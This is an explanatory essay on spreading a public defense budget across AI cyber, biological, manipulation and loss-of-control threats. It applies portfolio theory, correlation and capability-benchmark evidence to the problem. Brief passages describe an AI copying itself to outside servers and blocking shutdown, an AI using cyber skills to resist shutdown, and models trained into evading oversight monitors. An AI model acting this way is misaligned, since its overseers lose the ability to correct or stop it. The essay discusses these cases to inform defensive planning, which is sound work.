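# Dividing a defense budget across AI threats when threats and defenses can fail together

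## What does it mean to spread a defense budget across AI threats?

Governments and private funders pay for measures that protect the public against harm from artificial intelligence (AI). A health ministry may want companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders, an energy regulator may want power companies to keep better backups, and a research council may want to fund work on keeping AI systems under human direction. Because money is limited, funding one of these leaves less for the others. A defense portfolio is the set of protective measures that a budget pays for, with the share each receives. Choosing one means deciding how widely to spread the money.

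### Four threats and their defenses

The budget has to cover four threats: AI-enabled cyberattack, AI-enabled biological attack, AI-driven manipulation of information, and loss of control of AI systems. This list is partly a convention. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names almost the same four, except that its weapons category also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear arms. Chin's own analysis covers six risks, splits loss of control into a sudden and a gradual form, and leaves out manipulation. The number of threats matters to a funder who gives each an equal share, because adding a fifth would cut each share from 25% of the budget to 20%.

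An AI-enabled cyberattack is an intrusion into computer systems in which AI does part of the attacker's work, such as finding software flaws or writing malicious code. In a ransomware attack on a hospital, for example, the attackers encrypt patient records and demand payment, and surgery stops. If the hospital keeps an offline copy of its data, it can rebuild its systems without paying.

In an AI-enabled biological attack, someone uses AI to help make or release a pathogen. For example, a small group might deliberately start an outbreak after an AI system guides them through the laboratory steps they kept getting wrong. A typical defense is DNA synthesis screening, in which the company that makes the DNA compares each order with known dangerous sequences and refuses the ones that match.

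Manipulation means influencing people toward a goal without their full awareness or understanding. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from rational persuasion, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about where the line is. One harm would be a campaign of tailored messages that draws people into an extremist movement. A commonly proposed defense is to label AI-generated content.

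Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human control in ways that are very hard to reverse. Suppose an AI system that helps run a power grid copies itself to outside servers and blocks its operators' attempts to shut it down. The operators then can't trust it or easily remove it. A typical defense is to give the system only the permissions its task requires, so that it cannot copy itself.

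The definition above covers only loss of control that is "very hard to reverse", but existing definitions differ on this point. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research compared them and found that some require control to be lost permanently while others do not. They propose three degrees: "deviation" covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. The definition above excludes deviation. If it included deviation, the threat would consist mostly of frequent small accidents, and a planner would choose quite different defenses.

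Each threat has many possible defenses, because defenses can act at different moments. Bengio and colleagues sort them into those that resist a shock before it happens, those that absorb it by keeping vital functions going, those that help a society recover, and those that help it adapt so that the next shock does less damage. The table gives one example of each.

| Threat | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
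|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Multi-factor login | Separating networks so that an infection cannot travel | Offline backups | Reporting incidents to a qualified body |
| Biological attack | DNA synthesis screening | Contact tracing and quarantine | Stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics | Stronger international biosecurity rules |
| Manipulation | Media literacy and disclosure of synthetic content | Real-time detection of synthetic content | Corrections and notices to the public | Legal liability for undisclosed synthetic content |
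| Loss of control | Minimal permissions | Designs that keep a human in the loop | Incident response plans | Safety standards and insurance |

The first three rows follow Bengio and colleagues, who give no row for loss of control. The last row therefore combines their general-purpose measures with the restriction on permissions that Stix and colleagues recommend. Some of those general-purpose measures, such as incident response, would help against several threats at once.

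Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well most of the measures in the table work against AI threats in particular. They also found that labeling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and that there is little evidence that media education helps. A planner who put a little money in every box of the table would therefore spend some of it on boxes with almost no proven defenses.

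### Probability, expected loss and correlation

Comparing measures takes numbers. All the numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic, and none is an estimate of a real risk.

The expected loss from a threat over some period is the probability that it happens in that period multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a severe cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade and would do 100 units of harm. Its expected loss is 10 units. A biological attack with a 1% chance of happening in that decade and 2,000 units of harm has an expected loss of 20, so it is the larger threat by this measure even though it is less likely. A defense that halves the chance of the cyberattack removes 5 units of expected loss, while one that cuts the chance of the biological attack by a third removes about 6.7.

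Two threats also have a joint probability, which is the chance that both catastrophes happen in the same period. For example, each threat might have a 10% chance. If they are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of the other, their joint probability is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If an underlying cause tends to make them happen together, the joint probability is higher. It could be as high as 10%, in which case neither ever happens without the other.

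Correlation puts the strength of such a link on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for independent events. For two events A and B that either happen or do not, it is

correlation = (P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B)) / √(P(A)·(1 − P(A))·P(B)·(1 − P(B)))

where P stands for "probability of". The top of the fraction is the gap between the actual joint probability and the one that independence would give, and the bottom rescales the gap. With two 10% threats and a joint probability of 5.5%, the correlation is 0.045 / 0.09 = 0.5.

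| Outcome over the decade | Independent threats | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither catastrophe | 81% | 85.5% |
| Exactly one | 18% | 9% |
| Both | 1% | 5.5% |
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The double catastrophe becomes more than five times as likely, and a decade with no catastrophe also becomes slightly more likely. The expected number of catastrophes stays the same. Whether a planner should divide the money differently in the case shown in the right-hand column depends on how harms add up.

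### What Markowitz showed about diversification

The best-known argument for spreading money comes from finance. Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952) begins by attacking the rule that investors should simply seek the highest expected return. An investor who follows that rule puts everything into the security with the highest expected return. If several securities tie, any mixture of them is as good as any one of them alone, so the investor never has a reason to prefer a diversified portfolio. Markowitz thought diversification was plainly sensible and concluded that the rule was wrong.

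His replacement adds a second quantity, variance, the average squared distance between the actual return and the expected one. The more widely returns swing, the higher the variance. Markowitz's investor likes expected return and dislikes variance, so he considers only "efficient" portfolios, those for which no alternative offers a higher expected return without more variance, or less variance without a lower expected return.

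Correlation enters because the variance of a portfolio depends on how its holdings move together. Take n assets with equal shares of 1/n, each with variance s², and let every pair have correlation r. To get the variance of the whole, one adds up a term for each asset with itself and a term for each asset with every other. There are n terms of the first sort, each worth s²/n², which come to s²/n. There are n(n − 1) of the second, each worth r·s²/n², which come to (1 − 1/n)·r·s². So

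portfolio variance = s²/n + (1 − 1/n)·r·s²

When r = 0, the second part of the formula is zero, and four assets together have 25% of the variance of one. When r = 0.5, four assets have 62.5% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), ten have 55%, and a hundred have 50.5%. Adding assets shrinks the first part of the formula toward zero, but the second part grows toward r·s², so at r = 0.5 the variance always stays above 50% of one asset's.

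As Markowitz put it, "Diversification cannot eliminate all variance." His example was a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is riskier than the same money spread over railways, utilities, mines and factories because railways tend to do badly at the same time. However many assets an investor holds, their average covariance (correlation multiplied by the size of each asset's swings) sets a floor on the portfolio's variance. Markowitz (1976) later called this limit the "law of the average covariance" in *Markowitz Revisited*.

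### Where the comparison with investment breaks

The case for spreading money across securities does not apply directly to a government's spending on defenses, for several reasons.

A society faces all four threats from the start and can choose only how much of each to remove with its defense budget. If it spends nothing on biological defense, it still faces the whole biological threat. An investor, by contrast, starts with cash and chooses which risks to take on, so a security she doesn't hold adds nothing to her portfolio's variance.

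Economists call the reduction in expected harm from the next unit of spending the marginal return, and for most defenses it changes as spending grows. Giving a hospital its first offline backup prevents far more harm than giving it a sixth. In Markowitz's model, by contrast, the return on a security is the same for the first dollar as for the last.

Defenses also cannot be resold. An investor who changes her mind can sell her shares. A ministry that has trained biosecurity inspectors and stockpiled antibiotics can stop paying for them, but it cannot turn them into protection against ransomware. Mistakes in a defense portfolio therefore last longer than mistakes in a financial one.

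Markowitz's argument against the expected-return rule assumes, as he says in a footnote, that returns do not depend on the particular investor's portfolio. This is reasonable for a small shareholder, whose purchase of railway stock does not change how much freight the railway carries, but it fails when attackers watch what the defender does. If an AI developer monitors its users for signs of hacking, the hackers can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Bengio and colleagues note that this puts their activity beyond oversight. Money spent on the monitoring then returns less than it did in testing. Monitoring can also become less effective without a human opponent. When developers penalize a model for behavior that undermines oversight, training can produce a model whose behavior the monitors no longer catch.

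The aims also differ, because Markowitz's investor wants a good return without much fluctuation, whereas a society wants less harm. A country that loses exactly 50 units every decade has an expected loss of 50 and a variance of zero. A country that has a 10% chance of losing 100 units each decade, and otherwise loses nothing, has an expected loss of 10 and a variance of 900. Markowitz's efficiency test doesn't rank either above the other, because the first has lower variance and the second has lower expected loss. Most people would much rather live in the second country. Steady losses are preferable only if they are small, or if the largest swings do damage out of proportion to their size.

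### Three kinds of dependence

Defense budgeting does share finance's concern with things that go wrong together, which here can be threats, defenses, or one of each. Two events are dependent if knowing that one happened changes the probability of the other. Correlation is one measure of dependence.

Two threats are dependent when the chance of both catastrophes happening in the same period differs from the product of their separate chances, as in the right-hand column of the table above. Threats can be linked in this way because attackers and runaway AI systems would use the same abilities. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion among the capabilities that could contribute to loss of control, and mention that a system could use offensive cyber skills to resist attempts to shut it down. Progress in persuasion or cyber skills would also help a human attacker. A common driver is an underlying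 cause that raises several threats together.

Defenses depend on one another when the failure of one changes the chance that another fails. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. In AI defense, a hospital might detect intruders with the same software that a DNA company uses to screen orders. A flaw in that software could disable both defenses, even if the two threats are unrelated. This is called a common-cause failure.

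A threat and the failure of a defense are linked when the defense is more likely to fail during an attack than on an ordinary day. Tests in ordinary conditions will not reveal this link. For example, some organizations use AI systems to guard their networks, and an attacker who compromises such a system leaves the organization open to further attacks. The link can also arise without software, as when a pandemic makes nurses sick and so weakens the hospitals that are supposed to treat its victims.

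## When does correlation change how the money should be divided?

A link between two threats does not always matter to a budget. Two threats with a 10% chance each produce an expected 0.2 catastrophes whether or not they are correlated. If each catastrophe would do 100 units of harm regardless of the other, the expected harm is 20 units either way. (These numbers, and those in the examples below, are again illustrations.)

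### When losses simply add up

Economists call a loss additive when the total harm equals the sum of the separate harms. Write pᵢ for the probability of threat i and Lᵢ for the harm it would do. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, however the parts are related, so for four threats

expected total loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄

The formula contains no joint probabilities, and adding defenses doesn't introduce any as long as each defense works equally well whatever else is happening. If xᵢ is the money spent against threat i, and dᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of that threat that still gets through, each term becomes pᵢLᵢdᵢ(xᵢ). Correlation then changes only how widely outcomes vary around the average, which doesn't matter to a planner who only wants to minimize expected loss.

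Such a planner can find the best division by comparing marginal returns, meaning the expected harm prevented by the last unit of money spent on each threat. Suppose the last unit spent on biological defense prevents 4 units of expected harm and the last unit spent on cyber defense prevents 1. Moving a little money from cyber to biological defense then reduces the total expected harm, and further moves keep reducing it until the two marginal returns are equal. At the best division, therefore, every threat that receives money has the same marginal return, and a threat receives nothing only if its first unit would return no more than that. In symbols, −pᵢLᵢdᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every funded threat, where dᵢ′ is the rate at which the share getting through changes with spending and λ is the common marginal return.

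For example, suppose a cyberattack has an expected loss of 10 units and a biological attack 20, and each unit of money halves the remaining expected loss from the threat it is spent on. With five units to spend, the planner should put three into biological defense and two into cyber defense. This leaves 2.5 units of expected loss from each threat, or 5 in total. An even split would leave about 5.3, and spending everything on the biological threat would leave about 10.6.

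Now suppose that returns never diminish. Each unit of money removes 3 units of expected loss from the biological threat or 2 from the cyber threat, no matter how many units came before it. The planner should put all five units into biological defense, even if the two threats have nothing to do with each other. Diminishing returns are what justify spreading the money here, and low correlation has no part in it. (The rule needs returns to fall from the first unit onward, so it can fail for a defense that achieves little until spending passes some threshold.)

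Dividing a budget so that marginal returns are equal rarely means giving each defense an equal share. *Strategic Defense Against Hybrid Threats Under Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (Klug, Schmänk and colleagues, 2026) simulates a defender who divides 10 units of money among defenses against six emerging technologies. Each technology matures gradually, with occasional breakthroughs, and becomes dangerous once it passes a threshold. Each extra unit of defense helps less than the one before. Across 200 simulated futures, an equal split left an average loss of 157. A machine-learning system's allocation, fitted to these six technologies, left an average loss of 101 and gave two of them less than 0.1 units each.

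The experiment illustrates the rule but doesn't measure anything real, because Klug and colleagues chose most of the parameters at random. They also report the result inconsistently, listing 2.65 units for the fourth technology in their table but explaining in the text why it receives little. They computed the total loss by adding up what remained of the six threats, so if the technologies tended to break through together, the gap between good and bad futures would grow without changing the average loss under either allocation.

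### When catastrophes make each other worse

A loss is compounding when catastrophes that strike together do more harm than the same catastrophes apart. This often happens because the same people and equipment have to deal with all of them. Suppose a country has 10,000 intensive-care beds, and that 20% of the patients who get a bed die, compared with 60% of those who don't. An outbreak and a cyberattack on chemical plants each leave 8,000 people needing intensive care. If the two happen years apart, every patient gets a bed and 1,600 people die each time, or 3,200 in total. If they happen in the same month, 6,000 of the 16,000 patients go without a bed, and 5,600 people die.

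A small example shows what this does to a budget. Three threats A, B and C each have a 10% chance of happening, and n catastrophes in the same period cost 100n² units. One catastrophe therefore costs 100, two cost 400 and three cost 900. To find the expected loss, write n as the sum of three variables, each equal to 1 if its threat happens and 0 if it doesn't. Squaring the sum produces the square of each variable and twice the product of each pair. The square of 0 or 1 is the number itself, so its average is just the threat's probability. The product of two variables is 1 only if both threats happen, so its average is their joint probability. Hence

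E[n²] = sum of the probabilities + 2 × sum of the pairwise joint probabilities

If all three threats are independent, each pair has a joint probability of 1%, so E[n²] = 0.3 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.36 and the expected loss is 36 units. Eliminating any one threat lowers E[n²] to 0.2 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.22, which reduces the expected loss by 14 units, to 22.

Now suppose A and B have a joint probability of 5%, a correlation of about 0.44, while C stays independent of both. The expected loss rises to 100 × (0.3 + 2 × 0.07) = 44. Eliminating A leaves B and C, which are independent and have an expected loss of 22, so the saving is 22. Eliminating C leaves A and B, which have an expected loss of 100 × (0.2 + 2 × 0.05) = 30, so the saving is still 14.

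| | All three independent | A and B linked, C independent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no defense | 36 | 44 |
| Saved by eliminating A | 14 | 22 |
| Saved by eliminating C | 14 | 14 |
| Saved by eliminating either, if losses only added up | 10 | 10 |

If A and C cost the same to eliminate, A should come first. If A cost twice as much, C would be the better purchase, because the money that saves 11 units when spent on A would save 14 when spent on C.

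An investor who dislikes joint swings would usually hold less of two securities that rise and fall together. The same dislike gives the planner a reason to spend more on the linked pair, because the planner already faces both threats and is paying to remove them. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, since E[n²] equals the variance of n plus the square of its average. Linking A and B raises the variance from 0.27 to 0.35 and leaves the average at 0.3.

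How much correlation matters depends on how much worse the catastrophes make each other. If n catastrophes do 100n² units of harm, each one does 100 units and each pair that strikes together adds 200 more. If each pair added only 20, eliminating A in the linked case would save 11.2 units and eliminating C would save 10.4, a difference hardly large enough to change a budget. And if the first catastrophe destroyed everything there was to lose, a stronger link between A and B would make eliminating A worth less. So a planner with good evidence that two threats are correlated still needs to estimate the harm they would do together.

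### Defenses that fail when the threat rises

Dependence between a threat and the defense against it matters even when losses are additive and the planner cares only about averages. Let p be the probability of the threat in a given state of the world, and D the share of it that the defense lets through in that state. The risk that remains after the defense has done its work is p × D in each state, and its average over all states is

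E[p·D] = E[p]·E[D] + Cov(p, D)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the defense lets more through in states where the threat is high. The formula follows from the definition of covariance, E[p·D] − E[p]·E[D].

Suppose the world is either calm or in a surge, when a shared cause such as a jump in AI capability raises all the threats at once.

| State | Chance of the state | Probability of the threat | Share let through | Remaining risk |
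|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Surge | 20% | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Average | | 10% | 20% | 4% |

A planner who multiplied the two averages would expect a remaining risk of 2%. The actual risk is 4%, and the 2-percentage-point difference is the covariance. Ignoring the covariance can lead the planner to buy the wrong defense. A second defense that lets 30% through in every state has a worse average but leaves a risk of 3%. A third might let 40% through in calm periods and 15% in a surge, perhaps because its operators can call up reserve staff. It has the worst average of the three, at 35%, but leaves the smallest risk, at 2.5%.

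Averages mislead here because they weight each state by how long it lasts, when most of the danger falls in the surge. A buyer should ask what share of the attacks that the first defense faces get through, which here is 40% (4% out of 10%). Money for improvements should also go toward the surge, because halving the share that the first defense lets through then would lower the remaining risk by 1.8 percentage points, while making it perfect in calm periods would lower that risk by only 0.4.

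Counterterrorism planners have made this mistake before. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) examined that formula because several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect from terrorists relied on it. The formula multiplies the threat by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the damage that would follow. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that correlations among the three terms can reverse the formula's ranking, as happened above with the defenses that let through 20% and 30%. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also judged the formula inadequate for terrorism because the three terms are not usually independent.

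Part of the remedy is to estimate how well a defense works at each level of threat. Flood engineers do this when they estimate the chance that a levee will hold at a given water level. The National Research Council uses the example of New Orleans, where water rose over some levees during Hurricane Katrina. Others collapsed at water levels they were designed to withstand, because the soil beneath them was weaker than expected. Engineers would have learned little about either weakness from years without a severe storm.

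Human attackers make the problem harder because they can create the covariance on purpose. Hackers who learn that nobody watches a power company's alarms on Sundays will attack on a Sunday. The National Research Council concluded that estimates for each level of threat can capture dependence among the terms, but not how a defender's choices change what attackers do. Brown and Cox add that a forecast of where attackers will strike can be less accurate than a random guess if the attackers use it to choose their target.

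### Risk aversion about catastrophes

The planner in these examples minimizes expected harm. A risk-averse planner also cares about the spread of outcomes and will accept somewhat more harm on average to make the worst outcomes less likely. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss three problems devised by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life, so it rates all three as equally bad, at 200 expected deaths each, but Sunstein would give priority to the first.

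Risk aversion can make correlation matter even when harms simply add up, but it can also lead the planner to prevent less harm on average. Suppose each catastrophe does 100 units of harm, but a risk-averse planner scores n catastrophes as 100n². A and B are linked as before, and the planner can afford either to eliminate C or to stop 90% of A. Eliminating C prevents 10 units of expected harm, and stopping 90% of A prevents 9. On the planner's scale, however, eliminating C is worth 14 and stopping 90% of A is worth 19.8, so the planner chooses A. If one unit of harm is a thousand deaths, that choice leads to a thousand more deaths on average.

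Two common reasons for such aversion are that a large catastrophe can exceed a society's capacity to respond and that some losses are irreversible. Both are largely facts about the size of the harm. The 5,600 deaths in the earlier example already include the effect of the shortage of hospital beds. Rheinberger and Treich mention that the courts would probably not be working after a large asteroid strike, and a planner can count the results of that too. An irreversible loss of control does harm in every later decade, so an estimate that stops after ten years is too low. A planner who includes all these effects in the harm and then adds a penalty for large catastrophes has counted them twice.

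Irreversibility weakens a common argument for using plain expected loss, that good and bad luck even out over many decisions. They may even out for a ministry that approves hundreds of road schemes, but after an irreversible catastrophe there may be no later decisions to offset the loss.

In 1970, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind made a different argument for ignoring risk, which is that a government can divide a loss among so many taxpayers that each barely notices it. *Natural Disaster Risk Bearing Ability of Governments* (Hochrainer and Pflug, 2009) restates and criticizes this argument. The amount a person would pay to avoid a small gamble is roughly proportional to its variance. Dividing the gamble among n people divides each person's variance by n², so the total they would pay is proportional to n/n², or 1/n, which shrinks toward zero as the population grows.

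This works only while each person's share is small compared with what that person has. Hochrainer and Pflug describe how Germany raised more than it needed, mainly through taxes, to recover from floods in 2002 that did about €9.2 billion of direct damage. They contrast this with Honduras, where Hurricane Mitch did about $2 billion of damage, or roughly $320 per person. More than half of Hondurans lived below the poverty line, so extra taxes were not feasible. The argument fits deaths even less well, since a government cannot divide one death into a million small losses. According to *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, the argument also requires the benefits of a public project to be independent of the risks facing the whole economy. Defenses against catastrophe don't meet this condition, because they are worth most when the economy is in trouble.

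British guidance leaves some room for this. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, lets officials use expected values as central estimates. It also warns that the usual ranges often miss rare and extreme costs, such as those of a pandemic, and asks decision makers to consider their appetite for risk. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury by Freeman and Groom, recommends reducing the value of future benefits by 3% a year, including one percentage point for risks that projects share with the wider economy. It would allow exemptions for projects with significant "social insurance" properties. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026) gives flood defenses and public health preparedness as examples, and explains that such projects are often most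 valuable when things go badly. Many AI defenses would seem to qualify for an exemption.

There are still good reasons to be wary of a separate penalty for large catastrophes. Suppose every citizen has a 1% chance of dying, either independently or in a single event that kills everyone or no one. A catastrophe-averse planner would tax every citizen to replace the single event with independent deaths, even though nobody's chance of survival would improve. Citizens who cared only about their own prospects would all object. Many would also care whether their families and country survived, but a planner can count those losses as harm without a separate penalty. In surveys, Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it, although most of the surveys asked about fewer than 1,000 deaths.

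Some formulas for risk aversion also rank risks in the wrong order. Rheinberger and Treich describe a test in which regulators add a multiple of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) to the expected number of deaths, and reject a risk if the total is too high. With a multiple of 2, a town that is certain to lose 50 people scores 50. A town with a 50% chance of losing 50 people, and otherwise losing nobody, scores 25 + 2 × 25 = 75. The second town gets the worse score, although it never loses more people than the first and half the time loses none. Squaring the loss avoids this error, but the planner still has to decide how many extra expected deaths to accept to make the worst outcome less likely.

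## Do the AI threats rise together?

Growth in general AI capability may increase all four threats together. A new model that plans long tasks better than the last one and catches more of its own mistakes can help a criminal break into a company's network or help a novice work out why a laboratory procedure failed. It can also run more convincing fake accounts, and its operators would find it harder to contain if it ignored their instructions.

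Developers can raise several AI threats at once without intending to. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that they could train general-purpose models with skills in deception, cyber offense or weapons design without actively seeking those skills. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) says autonomy, which includes a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself, could be a common cause of many other harms.

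### A model with one common driver

The simplest way to put this hypothesis into numbers is to give each threat a level with two parts:

threat level i = √r × common driver + √(1 − r) × its own factor

The common driver is the same for every threat, and each threat also has its own factor, which covers whatever is particular to it, such as the price of laboratory equipment or the number of computers with out-of-date software. The driver and the factors are all independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The square roots keep the variance of each level at r + (1 − r) = 1 and make r the correlation between the levels of any two threats.

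A catastrophe happens when a threat's level passes a threshold. A standard normal quantity exceeds 1.28 about 10% of the time, so a threshold of 1.28 gives each threat a 10% chance. The table compares four such threats with and without a common driver. (These numbers are again invented, as are those in the later examples.)

| Outcome | No common driver (r = 0) | Common driver (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
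| Two given catastrophes both happen | 1% | 3.2% |
| All four happen | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| None happens | 65.6% | 74.1% |

The chance that two given catastrophes both happen roughly triples, and the chance that all four happen rises about ninetyfold. With a weaker correlation of r = 0.2, two given catastrophes would happen together 1.7% of the time.

A correlation of 0.5 between levels produces a smaller correlation between the catastrophes, because two levels can rise together without both passing the threshold. The earlier formula converts a joint probability of 3.2% into a correlation of about 0.25 between the catastrophes.

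In the model, threats surge together when the driver is high. With r = 0.5, each threat has a 3.5% chance of happening when the driver is at its average, 21% when it is one standard deviation above average, and 57% when it is two above.

This kind of correlation arises because nobody knows how fast AI capability will grow. If it grows faster than a planner expected, the estimates for all four threats are too low at the same time. Predictable growth would not have this effect. If everyone knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030, each threat might be more likely than it is today, but only the separate factors behind each threat would still be uncertain.

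### How closely AI abilities move together

Researchers measure AI abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organization, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as math and coding. Because of this agreement, Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks to place models on a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

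Factor analysis estimates how many hidden quantities are needed to explain such correlations, and several studies have found that a single one largely explains them. In Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance shared by 12 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used a related method on a wider set of benchmarks and attributed about half the variance to the first component. The methods differ too much to compare these percentages directly.

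*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors underlying those capabilities: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Larger models tended to score higher on all three, so abilities that form separate factors can still share a cause.

Benchmarks agree partly because models improve over time. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, and Epoch AI warns that this inflates correlations between benchmarks that cover many years of releases. A planner can foresee some of that growth, so the agreement that remains without it is more relevant. When Zhu adjusted every score for the model's release date, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample of 96 model configurations was too small to measure this change precisely, and the 95% interval ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Zhu also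 reports that adjusting for model size in a study by Kearns lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. A large common factor probably survives both adjustments. Neither figure estimates r, though, because both come from comparing models with one another, while r describes how dangers to society vary.

These benchmarks also leave out most of the abilities a defense planner worries about. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate cyber index. SecureBio, which tests AI models on tasks relevant to biosecurity, uses the same method for an index of biological ability. It reports that leading models have passed its human-expert baselines and are still improving. Epoch AI scales its domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so comparing them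 can reveal a sudden jump but cannot show whether the two abilities grow at the same rate.

AI cyber ability jumped in 2026. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the tests measured how well a model can exploit a software flaw. The evidence of a jump in finding flaws was weaker, because companies also began spending much more on looking for them. The estimate covers only cyber ability, so it cannot show whether biological and persuasive ability also jumped, as they would in a surge.

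The reason one factor dominates matters for a budget that runs for many years. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want many abilities and developers pay for them all. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller component. Claude models did relatively well at operating software and relatively badly on vision and advanced math, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. The link between threats would last as long as AI kept improving in the deep world, but it could weaken in the contingent world, for instance if developers stopped training their models in virology.

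### When developers declared danger thresholds

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the highest level and High is the next. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cyber. Seven months later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cyber. By OpenAI's definition, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, whose predecessor it had rated High.

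Over the same months, the biology rating did not change. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biological research. It has the same weights as Astra, which are the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical in cyber but High in biology and chemistry, the level it had given ChatGPT agent fifteen months earlier.

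Anthropic's ratings show a similar gap. A model reaches the lower chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model at CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, but did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, did not reach CB-2 either.

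These dates are weaker evidence than they seem that cyber and biological abilities rise at different rates. Even if the two rose at exactly the same rate, developers would declare the thresholds at different times if one was harder to reach. "Critical" refers to different abilities in cyber and in biology, and nobody has put them on a common scale. The dates also depend on how cautious the developer is. OpenAI, for example, made its February 2026 designation as a precaution.

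GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a more direct sign that biology has a factor of its own. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5 further, and it did better than GPT-5.5 on tests of beneficial biological work, while its abilities outside biology stayed comparable. Developers can therefore raise biological skill without raising other skills.

There is also reason to expect cyber ability to advance first. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that most other dangerous abilities will emerge less dramatically and less evenly. Whole cyber operations take place online, and training favors skills such as coding, where answers are relatively easy to check. A developer can run a program in seconds, while testing a laboratory protocol may take weeks.

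### Persuasion and control

Persuasive ability seems to depend less on general capability. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after its initial training on a large body of text, made models up to 51% more persuasive. Changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both increased persuasiveness more than making the model larger did. A propagandist could therefore make an existing model more persuasive through post-training, without waiting for a more capable one.

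Persuasion has still improved over the same period as the other abilities. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But the abilities do not always improve together. Opus 5.5 equaled or beat Mythos 5.1 on the cyber tests, yet a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic had models plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign.

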